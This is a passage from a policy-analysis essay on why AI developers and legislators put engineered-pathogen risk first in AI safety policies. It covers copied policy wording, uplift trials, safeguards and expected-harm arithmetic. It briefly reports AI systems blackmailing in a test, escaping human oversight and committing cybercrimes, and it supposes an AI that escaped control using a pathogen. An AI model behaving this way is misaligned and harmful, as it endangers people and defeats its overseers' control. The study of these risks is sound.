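The first developer follows its own evidence. If the second has evidence for the same answer, it agrees, and otherwise it tosses the coin. Both therefore choose the right answer with probability

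0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595

and both choose the wrong one with probability

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195.

In the remaining 0.21 of cases they split, their evidence cancels out, and the third developer starts afresh.

If the first two developers agree, everyone after them makes the same choice. If both chose pathogens and the third developer's evidence points elsewhere, Bayes' rule still gives pathogens a 57% chance of being the right answer, so the third developer chooses pathogens too. Splits can't continue forever, so the group eventually settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or about one time in four. Twelve developers who pooled their evidence and took a majority vote would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

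A cascade is also fragile because it is based on so little evidence. Whether two developers have joined it or twenty, one contradictory published result as reliable as a single developer's evidence would make the next developer rely on its own evidence again.

Real AI developers differ from the ones in the model in ways that make a permanent mistake less likely. They publish their reasons and test results as well as their choices, so a newcomer can check the reasoning, although they withhold some of this material on pathogens for fear of helping an attacker. They can change their minds, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion and nuclear weapons from its tracked categories. They can also list several dangers at once, so they give up little by adding a doubtful one.

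Two other differences make one more likely. The model treats each developer's evidence as independent, but real developers consulted the same small group of specialists. Real companies also benefit from resembling each other, which could lead them to keep a mistake even after the evidence contradicted it.

### The first policies

Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised to test for biological danger before any of them had a policy. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments they accepted that July. "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks" come first on its list of what testers should examine. The companies also promised to set up or join a forum to "develop, advance, and adopt shared standards". Within a week, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had announced the Frontier Model Forum. Some of the later similarity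 was deliberate, because the government had asked for shared standards.

The first three policies describe the danger in different words. In September 2023 Anthropic reserved stronger safeguards for models that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" compared with search engines or textbooks, and gave instructions for building bioweapons as an example of an early warning sign. OpenAI's first version concerned help to anyone with "basic training in a CBRN-relevant field", such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. Google DeepMind set a level for models capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". The differences suggest each company wrote its own clause, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind both focused on help to non-experts.

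Later versions use more similar wording. Anthropic's October 2024 revision referred to people with "basic technical backgrounds", and six months later OpenAI defined a novice as someone with a "basic relevant technical background". OpenAI may have borrowed the phrase, or both companies may have taken it from the same advisers. G42's "only introductory biology experience" appears to be adapted directly from OpenAI's reference to a biology course.

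In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments. METR (2024) points out that only three already had detailed policies, all of which covered biological weapons. The other thirteen had until a summit in Paris the following February to write their own. The commitments don't name any particular weapon, but the companies agreed to define thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. A day later, ministers from more than two dozen countries issued their own statement in Seoul. One severe risk they cited was AI helping "non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons.

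A company that had never written such a policy could easily find out what others expected. In its first guide to these policies, the Frontier Model Forum advised covering CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and it cited METR's collection of excerpts in a footnote as a source of examples. This list was a focal point, since a newcomer wanted one that officials and competitors would recognise. Copying it was also imitation under uncertainty, in DiMaggio and Powell's sense. A cascade is harder to show, because that would require finding a company that followed the others even though its own evidence pointed away from biology, and companies rarely publish such evidence.

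### An emerging consensus

By June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum was more confident. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that "consensus is emerging" on CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. On biology, it says AI "could lower barriers to developing weapons of mass destruction". The evidence for the consensus is thinner than the phrase suggests. Six Forum members had policies, and the Forum reports that each policy covers at least two of the three areas, so a company could leave out biology and still count as part of the consensus.

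The same report lists four features of the risks that belong in such policies, and they closely match four of the five criteria OpenAI had published two months earlier. OpenAI's "net new" harm corresponds to the Forum's "heightened marginal risk", and "instantaneous or irremediable" to "instantaneous or potentially irreversible". Both lists include severity, and what OpenAI calls plausibility the Forum calls credibility. Only measurability is missing from the Forum's list. OpenAI belongs to the Forum, so either could have influenced the other. Either way, the report is weak evidence that outsiders had examined OpenAI's criteria and independently agreed with them.

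The Forum acknowledges that developers "rely on limited evidence" when they judge how harm might occur, and that they draw on the same kinds of outside research. Even so, newcomers who read that a consensus is emerging have a reason to join it, and the consensus grows when they do.

### A missing comma

Governments borrowed more openly. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, published a voluntary code for AI developers, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The EU passed its AI Act the following year, and the Act's *Recital 110* explains what could make a general-purpose model dangerous. In July 2025 the EU added a code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the Act. The relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

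| Document | Date | Words used for the biological danger |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" |
| G7 code | October 2023 | "barriers to entry … for weapons development, design acquisition, or use" |
| AI Act, recital 110 | 2024 | "barriers to entry can be lowered, including for weapons development, design acquisition, or use" |
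| EU code of practice | July 2025 | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" in the design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use of weapons |

The White House listed development, design, acquisition and use. The G7 version omitted the comma after "design", leaving "design acquisition", which has no clear meaning. The EU's law contains the same mistake. Scholars use shared mistakes to trace how old manuscripts were copied, because two writers are much less likely to make the same error independently than to reach the same idea. The European drafters attributed their list to "international approaches", and they almost certainly used the G7 text.

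The code of practice rewords the clause and removes the error. It cites recital 110 and "international approaches" as grounds for its choice of risks. These references lead back to a list that several of the regulated companies had accepted at the White House in 2023.

Besides the biological clause, the G7 and the EU adopted the White House's items on cyberattacks, on models that copy themselves and on bias, in much the same words. The EU also repeated a G7 warning about chain reactions that "could affect up to an entire city". Borrowing explains how the biological clause reached the EU, but not why later drafters kept it when they shortened the list. The code of practice names only four risks that every company must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It lists bias only among the examples that companies should consider.

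### When the law points back to the industry

*California SB 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In one of the three kinds of incident it covers, a model gives "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon. The definition does not repeat the G7's wording, but the law does require large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their policies. Companies wrote the first policies, and their industry body described what those policies had in common as a consensus, so California is now asking companies how they follow a consensus drawn from the industry's own policies.

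Legislators also relied on familiar evidence. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for members before a hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drew its paragraph on biological weapons from the one-hour classroom exercise at MIT. The committee wrote that chatbots "generated detailed protocols", although the students had mostly received links to published methods. Better evidence was available in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which the committee cited for an experiment on blackmail and which also reports the company's controlled trial of attack plans.

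Industry opposition to the bill left its list of dangers mostly unchanged. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that legislators removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. One amendment affected biology by exempting information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Testers make a similar comparison when they measure uplift, the help a model gives beyond what people could get elsewhere. Anthropic supported the bill, and several trade associations opposed it or wanted further changes.

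New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths, twice California's figure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Its weapons clause covered "creation or use", wording also used in SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk.

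New York's adoption of California's definition is the clearest case of coercive pressure in the sequence, because Governor Hochul could refuse to sign the bill. Legislators accepted the definition as part of a bargain over the whole law, so its inclusion adds almost nothing to the evidence that AI makes biological attacks more likely.

### Why so many parties could agree

Unusually few companies and governments had reason to object to the biological clause, which made them more willing to copy it. The attacker in the scenario is an outsider, usually a terrorist or a lone fanatic, so no government or company has to admit that it might be the culprit. Most countries have belonged for decades to a treaty that bans biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum similarly observes that governments generally acknowledge the risks in these policies and may already have laws and norms for them, whereas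 "cultural factors" can affect how people see other risks from AI.

In 2025 Donald Trump's administration abandoned much of Biden's approach to AI but kept its concern about pathogens. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, tells officials to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the government's main guide to AI risk. But the plan's biosecurity section warns that AI could help malicious people make pathogens, and calls for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The plan also asks the government's AI testers to look for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Officials from both administrations could support work on pathogens because it looked like defence. They disagreed about bias and misinformation, where any rule involves a judgement about what people may say.

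National security arguments apply to cyberattacks too, but restricting AI's cyber capabilities costs the industry more than restricting its biological ones. Programmers are among AI companies' most valuable customers, and people who defend networks need many of the same abilities as those who attack them. The companies' promises of July 2023 reflect this difference. The White House text notes that cyber capabilities can help defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system", but its biological clause has no such reservation. This difference in commercial cost may partly explain why pathogens became more prominent than cyberattacks, which ease of testing could not explain.

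Very few paying customers want to make a pathogen, so a company can block such requests without losing much income. Rules against mass manipulation might affect advertising, and rules against emotional dependence could affect how companies design their chatbots. Biological safeguards can also stop legitimate scientists, but most of that burden falls on biologists, who make up a small part of the market. The European Commission code recognises that protecting against misuse "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities" takes more technical effort than a cruder method.

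### The June 2026 letter to Congress

The widest agreement came in June 2026, when the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published an open letter it had helped to organise, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026). That week, NSCEB (2026), a commission that Congress created to study biotechnology and national security, counted 69 leaders among the signatories. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the heads of AI at Microsoft and Meta. Others had been part of the biosecurity debate for years, including Richard Danzig, Kevin Esvelt and Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

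The signatories asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA, and manufacturers of the machines that produce it, to check every order for dangerous sequences and confirm that the customer is legitimate. Sellers would also keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that the checks missed. Many of the largest suppliers have done this voluntarily for years. The signatories called their letter a "rare moment of agreement across stakeholders that are often at odds".

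The request was easy to agree to. It required nothing of AI developers, because their chief executives were asking Congress to regulate a different industry. Leaders of that industry also signed, including the chief executive of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA manufacturer. Companies that already screen would lose little, and a law would take away the advantage of competitors that don't. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) points out that smaller firms could use one of several free screening tools. Ben Brooks, a signatory at Harvard, called the issue "important and tractable" in remarks reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026).

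The signatories wrote that the evidence on present threats from AI was "genuinely mixed", though they found the trend hard to dispute, and that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". That let the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor sign, even though he co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book critical of exaggerated claims about AI. By signing, he and many others endorsed screening, but not necessarily the view that engineered pathogens should come first in AI testing.

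In the letter, the executives had described a "real possibility" that barriers of knowledge would erode. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, reported the letter under a less cautious headline, in which they warned that AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons".

A second appeal, in September, asked for far more from AI developers. After the summer's incidents with AI agents, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote to Senate leaders to request binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits of advanced models. They cited models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, and did not mention pathogens. Advocates can therefore make tougher demands on developers without the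 biological scenario, whereas the appeal that united the industry's leaders concerned biology and placed no demands on their own products.

### The same answer, or the same experts?

A simpler explanation for this agreement may be that several competent groups looked at the same facts about epidemics and language models and independently put engineered pathogens near the top of their lists. They might then have copied each other's wording for convenience, as lawyers copy a standard contract.

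Some of the record supports this reading. The first three developers described the danger in different words, as one would expect if each had thought about it. OpenAI later removed two dangers from its tracked categories but kept biology, so it was not simply preserving its 2023 list. Cohere signed the Seoul commitments and still published a policy in which METR found no biological category, so the pressure to conform was evidently weak enough for a company to resist.

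The difficulty is that the developers' advisers shared so many colleagues, funders and early experiments. Statisticians have a formula for how much such overlap matters. If *n* opinions are equally reliable and each pair has a correlation of *r*, their average is worth as much as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent opinions. With twelve policies and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about 1.8. With a correlation of 0.2 it is 3.75. Nobody has measured the real figure, but even modest overlap removes most of the reassurance that twelve matching policies seem to offer.

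Professional ties also connect the laws. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, was one of the chairs who drafted the EU's safety chapter, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). He also led the international review of AI risks that California's analysts used to explain the dangers to legislators. He is an obvious choice for both jobs and may well be right about the danger, but his role in both means that the EU and California did not list biological weapons entirely independently.

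## Whether the evidence justifies the priority

Twelve matching policies may be worth only two or three independent opinions, so agreement can't settle whether engineered pathogens deserve their place. That depends on the argument for them. Anthropic published one of the fullest versions in September 2025, and it comes down to four premises:

- A pandemic could kill far more people than other attacks.
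- The materials and equipment for making a pathogen are getting easier to obtain.
- AI supplies knowledge that would-be attackers lack.
- Testing models and adding safeguards makes an attack less likely.

A gap in any of them weakens the whole case. Good advice from a chatbot adds little danger if nobody can get the materials, and measuring misuse protects no one if the company can't prevent it. Anthropic concedes that the scenario is unlikely, and adds in a footnote that its staff disagree about how large the risk is.

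### How a small probability decides the ranking

One way to compare a rare disaster with a common one is to multiply each one's probability by the harm it would do, which gives its expected harm. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented case | Chance in a year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic, higher guess | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 1,000 |
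| Engineered pandemic, lower guess | 1 in 1 million | 10 million | 10 |
| Major cyberattack | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

The pandemic's expected harm is ten times the cyberattack's if its annual probability is one in 10,000, the same at one in 100,000, and a tenth as large at one in a million. History can't show whether the highest or lowest guess is closer, because it would take about 30,000 years without an engineered pandemic to reject even the highest with 95% confidence. Two careful people can therefore disagree a hundredfold about the probability, and so about which risk is greater, without either making a factual error.

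AI safety policies can affect only the part of the risk that AI adds. Suppose that without AI, the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people is one in 10,000. If AI raises that chance by 50%, it adds 500 expected deaths a year. If AI raises it by 5%, it adds 50. Estimates of cyberattack risk need the same correction, since people could already attack networks without AI.

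A critic could object that this kind of reasoning would give priority to any imagined disaster with a high enough death toll. The pathogen scenario has a firmer basis than most because natural epidemics have killed millions. But those epidemics show only how bad a pandemic can be. Researchers have to study separately, step by step, whether someone could start one with AI's help.

### Severity and materials

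The premise about severity has the best support. Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* cites estimates that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520.

The usual objection is that few attacks would come close to the 10 million deaths in the table. Anthrax, for instance, does not spread from person to person. According to Transformer, experts doubt that even the best virologists could now create a pathogen that is lethal, highly contagious and able to spread unnoticed. That figure of 10 million should therefore be multiplied by the chance of a pandemic, which is much smaller than the chance of an attack. If only one release in ten led to sustained spread, multiplying it by the chance of a release would overstate the expected harm tenfold.

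On materials, Anthropic points to cheaper synthetic DNA, standard kits and easier access to ordinary laboratory equipment. Virology experts reply that a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire without anyone noticing, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI. People who worry more about the risk answer that many scientists already work in such a laboratory.

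It is unclear how many Americans have the resources to misuse a viral genome. Olvera interviewed experienced biosecurity practitioners in 2026 and asked two of them for an estimate. Matt Sharkey of RAND started with about 100,000 academic biologists and doctoral students and removed those without the skills or equipment, which left 6,000 to 10,000. He thought that including the private sector could multiply the total by 1.5 to 3. Michael Montague of the Quantum Biology Institute started with up to 700,000 people and ended with 40 to 70. They disagreed about how difficult one technical stage is and whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night.

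Montague's estimate makes the present danger look smaller but leaves AI more room to increase it. If AI gives the ability to 50 more people, the number who have it doubles from a base of 50 but grows by only 0.5% from a base of 10,000.

If equipment and DNA are getting cheaper, the risk grows whether or not AI improves, and controlling their sale is a more direct remedy than testing chatbots. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that repairing basic gaps in biosecurity would bring "the most bang for our buck". None of the laboratory trials described below tests the premise about equipment and DNA, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and everything in it.

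### Plans on paper

Most experiments test whether AI supplies missing knowledge. The early ones asked people to plan an attack on paper and compared those who had a language model with those who had only the internet. RAND's January 2024 study of 45 people with varying experience of biology and language models found no statistically significant difference between the groups. RAND concluded that the models of the day "did not measurably change the risk". OpenAI's trial the same year, with 50 people who had doctorates in biology and 50 undergraduates, also found no statistically significant uplift from GPT-4.

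*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), the best-known scientific critique of the priority, relied heavily on these two trials. It concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biology, and that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Its deeper objection was that finding information is only an early stage of an attack, and that nobody had studied how better information affects the later stages. It called for research on the whole chain, including materials, skills and facilities.

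Peppin worked for the research arm of Cohere, the developer in METR's survey whose safety policy has no biological category. Cohere had something to gain from that conclusion, although many co-authors came from universities and independent institutes. The critique fairly reflected the evidence available in 2024. But neither trial could rule out a small effect, and both used models that are now several generations old.

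In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, by contrast, plans written with the model scored 2.53 times as high as plans written with the internet alone. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had only 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic hired through two contractors, and that the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. It lists no comparable trial at six other companies, but it omits OpenAI's 2024 trial.

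Anthropic attributes the change since RAND's trial to better models. That is probably part of the explanation, but the trials also differed in other ways, such as Anthropic's removal of the model's safeguards. The evidence is also less independent than it looks. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that Casagrande chaired, took part in both the RAND and OpenAI trials, and Deloitte, which bought Gryphon in 2024, graded Anthropic's trial a year later.

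The meaning of 2.53 is also uncertain. The score depends on a marking scheme that Anthropic has not published, so a plan that scores 2.53 times as high is not 2.53 times as likely to work. Ho and Berg also found a problem in the system card with Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk, which was a fivefold increase. The internet group averaged 25%, so a model would have to bring the average to 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%. The actual increase of 2.53 times implies an average of about 63%.

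Ho and Berg nevertheless thought that Anthropic was largely right to add its safeguards. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make a biological weapon, but the tests didn't rule it out. They differ from Peppin and colleagues mainly over the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues wanted proof of danger before governments and companies committed so much effort to biological risk, whereas Anthropic wanted proof of safety before it released a model without extra protection, and a trial in 2025 provided neither.

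### Work on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used problems with known answers, which leave graders less to interpret than the documents produced in a planning exercise. Its 57 participants, 47 of whom had a scientific background, worked on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with language models answered about 17% correctly, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The abstract describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy was actually a little more than three times as high.

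Novices using models beat specialists on three of the four problem sets for which specialists' scores were available, but the specialists had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to use them well.

On one long task, people with a model did no better than people without one. The researchers suspect this was because they had given everyone the necessary scientific paper. If so, the models were helping mostly by finding the right source. That matters for the threat model because people may find the same source with a search engine, only more slowly.

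This is strong evidence that models supply knowledge. It doesn't show whether someone could use that knowledge in a laboratory, where most of the difficulty would probably arise, given decades of argument about tacit knowledge.

### Hands in the laboratory

In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot trial in which eight people followed basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and the others with only the internet. Claude gave no visible advantage. Surprisingly, everyone did well, so Anthropic suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had thought. Anthropic acknowledged that eight people doing simple work can't support much of a conclusion either way, and it helped pay for a larger trial.

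*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reported the results of that trial. The non-profit Active Site ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together modelled the production of a harmless virus, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

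The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% with models and 12% without. The large benefit they expected from the models did not appear.

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled results across all five tasks after the trial, and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.62. In a separate analysis, the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked.

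The participants themselves were less positive about the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Over the weeks, people with access to models came to think less of them, and people without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain any materials, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. In these ways the setting was easier than a real attack. But participants couldn't study outside the sessions and had only eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker might spend far longer.

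The trial weakened the claim that chatbots would soon turn amateurs into competent virus makers, at least for models from mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about models from late 2026. SecureBio and RAND have since examined why the chatbots' help failed, and their findings make the trial's result less reassuring.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., November 2026) draws on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. On one task, Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 of the people with models chose the right materials but only 12 finished, which suggested that the main obstacle was a lack of practical skill. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used a wrong one, and the models had often advised them badly. By the new count, only 29 people had made choices that could have worked. Twelve successes out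 of 29 is a rate of 41%, compared with 21% under the original count.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been more skilled at the practical work, and it covers only one of the five tasks. A new trial would be needed to show whether better advice produces more successes, but the failure of the 2025 models can no longer count as proof that practical skill is an insurmountable barrier.

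Other evidence from 2026 suggests that models still help less with laboratory work than with desk work. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less from it in experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November, introduces 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. GPT-6 Astra did better on them than its predecessor, though OpenAI still found weaknesses. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people gain laboratory skill by working beside someone who already has it, and that no amount of reading replaces this. The novices in Active Site's trial had nobody to learn from, and most failed.

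### Motive and ability

Even large uplift would matter little if nobody wanted to use it. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Transformer quotes, Dario Amodei argues that the people who want to kill indiscriminately and the people with the skill to make a pathogen have mostly been different people. A powerful model could give that skill to those who want to kill, and if many of them had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

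Transformer notes that American universities produce nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related fields every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Batalis comments that people with the skill to make a biological weapon don't necessarily want to use one. The rarity of attacks is good evidence about biologists but weaker evidence against Amodei, whose argument concerns people who would never have finished a doctorate.

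A rough calculation shows how much depends on his premise. At the current rate, universities would produce 250,000 such graduates in 25 years, and the FBI blamed one scientist for a fatal attack over a period of about that length. If AI gave 100 million people the same ability, and they carried out such attacks at the same rate, there would be 400 attackers in 25 years. This estimate is only an illustration, since a rate based on one case could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The estimate also assumes that a chatbot can replace years of training and access to a laboratory, which no trial has come close to showing.

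The practitioners Olvera spoke to would also object to the rate, since they consider pathogens poor weapons even for someone with AI's help. Olvera adds that advocacy groups have an incentive to stress worst cases, while many of the people who know the most don't write in public. That may be true, but she spoke to few practitioners, and other specialists in laboratory biology, including Esvelt, are among those warning about the risk.

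### What developers conclude about current models

Developers have become more worried since the trials of 2024. In December 2025, according to Transformer, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic calls this level CB-1 and concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

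Anthropic's finding about known weapons seems to conflict with Active Site's trial because the two used different standards. Active Site measured what people completed with models from 2025. Anthropic judged a much newer model, and had already chosen to treat serious doubt as a reason for caution.

Anthropic recently changed the higher threshold, so verdicts under the new wording are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

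Trained scientists may gain more than novices do. Transformer reports that when Google and Anthropic asked experts to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up experts but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor strategic advice. Anthropic's system cards also describe trials of more demanding work, including a virology uplift trial for a higher safety level and, later, a trial in creative biology. In August 2026 the company announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, a useful step in developing drugs. It acknowledged that Claude's growing independence in research could also help someone develop a weapon.

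### Whether testing and safeguards reduce the danger

A test reduces risk only if someone acts on the result, usually by adding a safeguard that works. None of the trials above compared the same model with and without its safeguards, so they provide little direct evidence for the last premise.

The computer-based trial comes closest. Nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This is weaker evidence that safeguards hardly hinder misuse than the researchers took it to be, because someone who doesn't mention a refusal may never have asked for anything that a safeguard should block, and many of the questions came from ordinary scientific tests. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, the first model with Anthropic's stronger filters.

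Filters can also block people with harmless requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the biology requests it blocked by about 85%, because so many of them were harmless. It kept its restrictions on subjects such as virology and toxicology. As of November, everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This hinders less research than a single filter for everyone would, but it depends on Anthropic being able to recognise trustworthy scientists.

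The assumption matters because scientists are the people most able to misuse the help. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses the five cases Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic's monitoring found these cases, which counts in its favour, but Gounder complains that no law required the company to act.

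RAND's report of August 2026 relies less on any single developer. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes nine measures to restrict dangerous information and materials, detect misuse and deter attackers. RAND calls the risk potentially catastrophic yet manageable. It treats public health preparation as a deterrent, because an attacker has less reason to release a disease that doctors can quickly contain. The lead author, Steph Guerra, said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", and worried more about open biological data and tools than about those companies already keep private.

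If RAND is right, a developer's safeguards are one useful layer of protection among several. They can stop someone who depends on the best commercial models, but they don't affect open models or unscreened DNA orders. Norwood, in an article for the University of Cambridge, calls the move from design to the physical world "a significant pinch point", which also suggests putting some of the protection at that step.

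### Biology's share of AI risk

The priority would be easier to judge if forecasters had estimated how much of the total danger from AI comes from engineered pathogens. Forecasts usually treat AI and pandemics as separate causes, so they give only a rough upper limit on that share.

In the 2022 tournament, specialists thought AI three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause human extinction by 2100. If every such pandemic involved AI, biology would make up a quarter of the combined risk if the AI estimate included none of these pandemics, and a third if it already included all of them. Ord put the risk at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, which gives the same range. The superforecasters' figures give less than 3% on either assumption. These shares are upper limits, since people could also cause a pandemic without AI.

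The order changes if the threshold is a million deaths rather than extinction. In the Oxford survey of 2008, the median estimate of the chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least that many people by 2100 was three times the estimate for superintelligent AI. On the same generous assumption that every such pandemic involves AI, and that the two causes don't overlap, biology's share would rise to three-quarters.

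A developer that wants to prevent millions of deaths therefore has a better case for putting pathogens first than one that wants to prevent extinction. The risks from pathogens and from loss of control over AI may also overlap, because an AI system that escaped human control might use a pathogen as a weapon. A filter that blocks dangerous questions from human users would offer little protection in that case, though screening DNA orders might help.

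### What one more test is worth

Even if engineered pathogens were the largest risk, the next test need not be about them. A test's value depends on how likely its result is to change a decision and how much harm that change would prevent.

In the invented example from earlier, an engineered pandemic causes 1,000 expected deaths a year and a cyberattack causes 100. Suppose a developer already applies its strictest biology safeguards and is considering one more set of virology questions. It expects a high score and would keep the safeguards whatever the result, so the questions would save almost no lives. A new cyber test has a 20% chance of exposing a weakness whose repair would halve the expected deaths from cyberattacks. That test would save 0.2 × 50, or 10 lives a year on average, so it is the better choice even though the cyber risk is a tenth as large.

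Now suppose the developer could instead run a laboratory trial with its newest model, and the trial had a 20% chance of leading to protections that cut the pandemic risk by a tenth. That would save 0.2 × 100, or 20 lives a year on average. Biology comes first again, but only because the test is different. The trial would cost far more than a set of questions, so the developer would also have to compare the lives saved per dollar or per week of specialists' time.

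A biology test can also be valuable if it shows that a safeguard is unnecessary and the developer is willing to remove that safeguard, because scientists can then get help that had been blocked.

On present evidence, more question sets for novices are hard to justify at companies that already assume their models can help with known weapons. The case is stronger for testing whether safeguards hold and for trials of current models in real laboratories, especially with trained scientists, because the results could still change what a developer does.

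## What happened when other fields prepared for one disaster

American nuclear regulators, American emergency planners and British health officials each organised their work around one disaster and then faced a different one, and official inquiries later examined the results. Atmospheric scientists who agreed about a threat to the ozone layer had far more success. All four groups had good reasons for their choice of threat, so their results differed mainly because of how they acted on it.

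### A large pipe and a small valve

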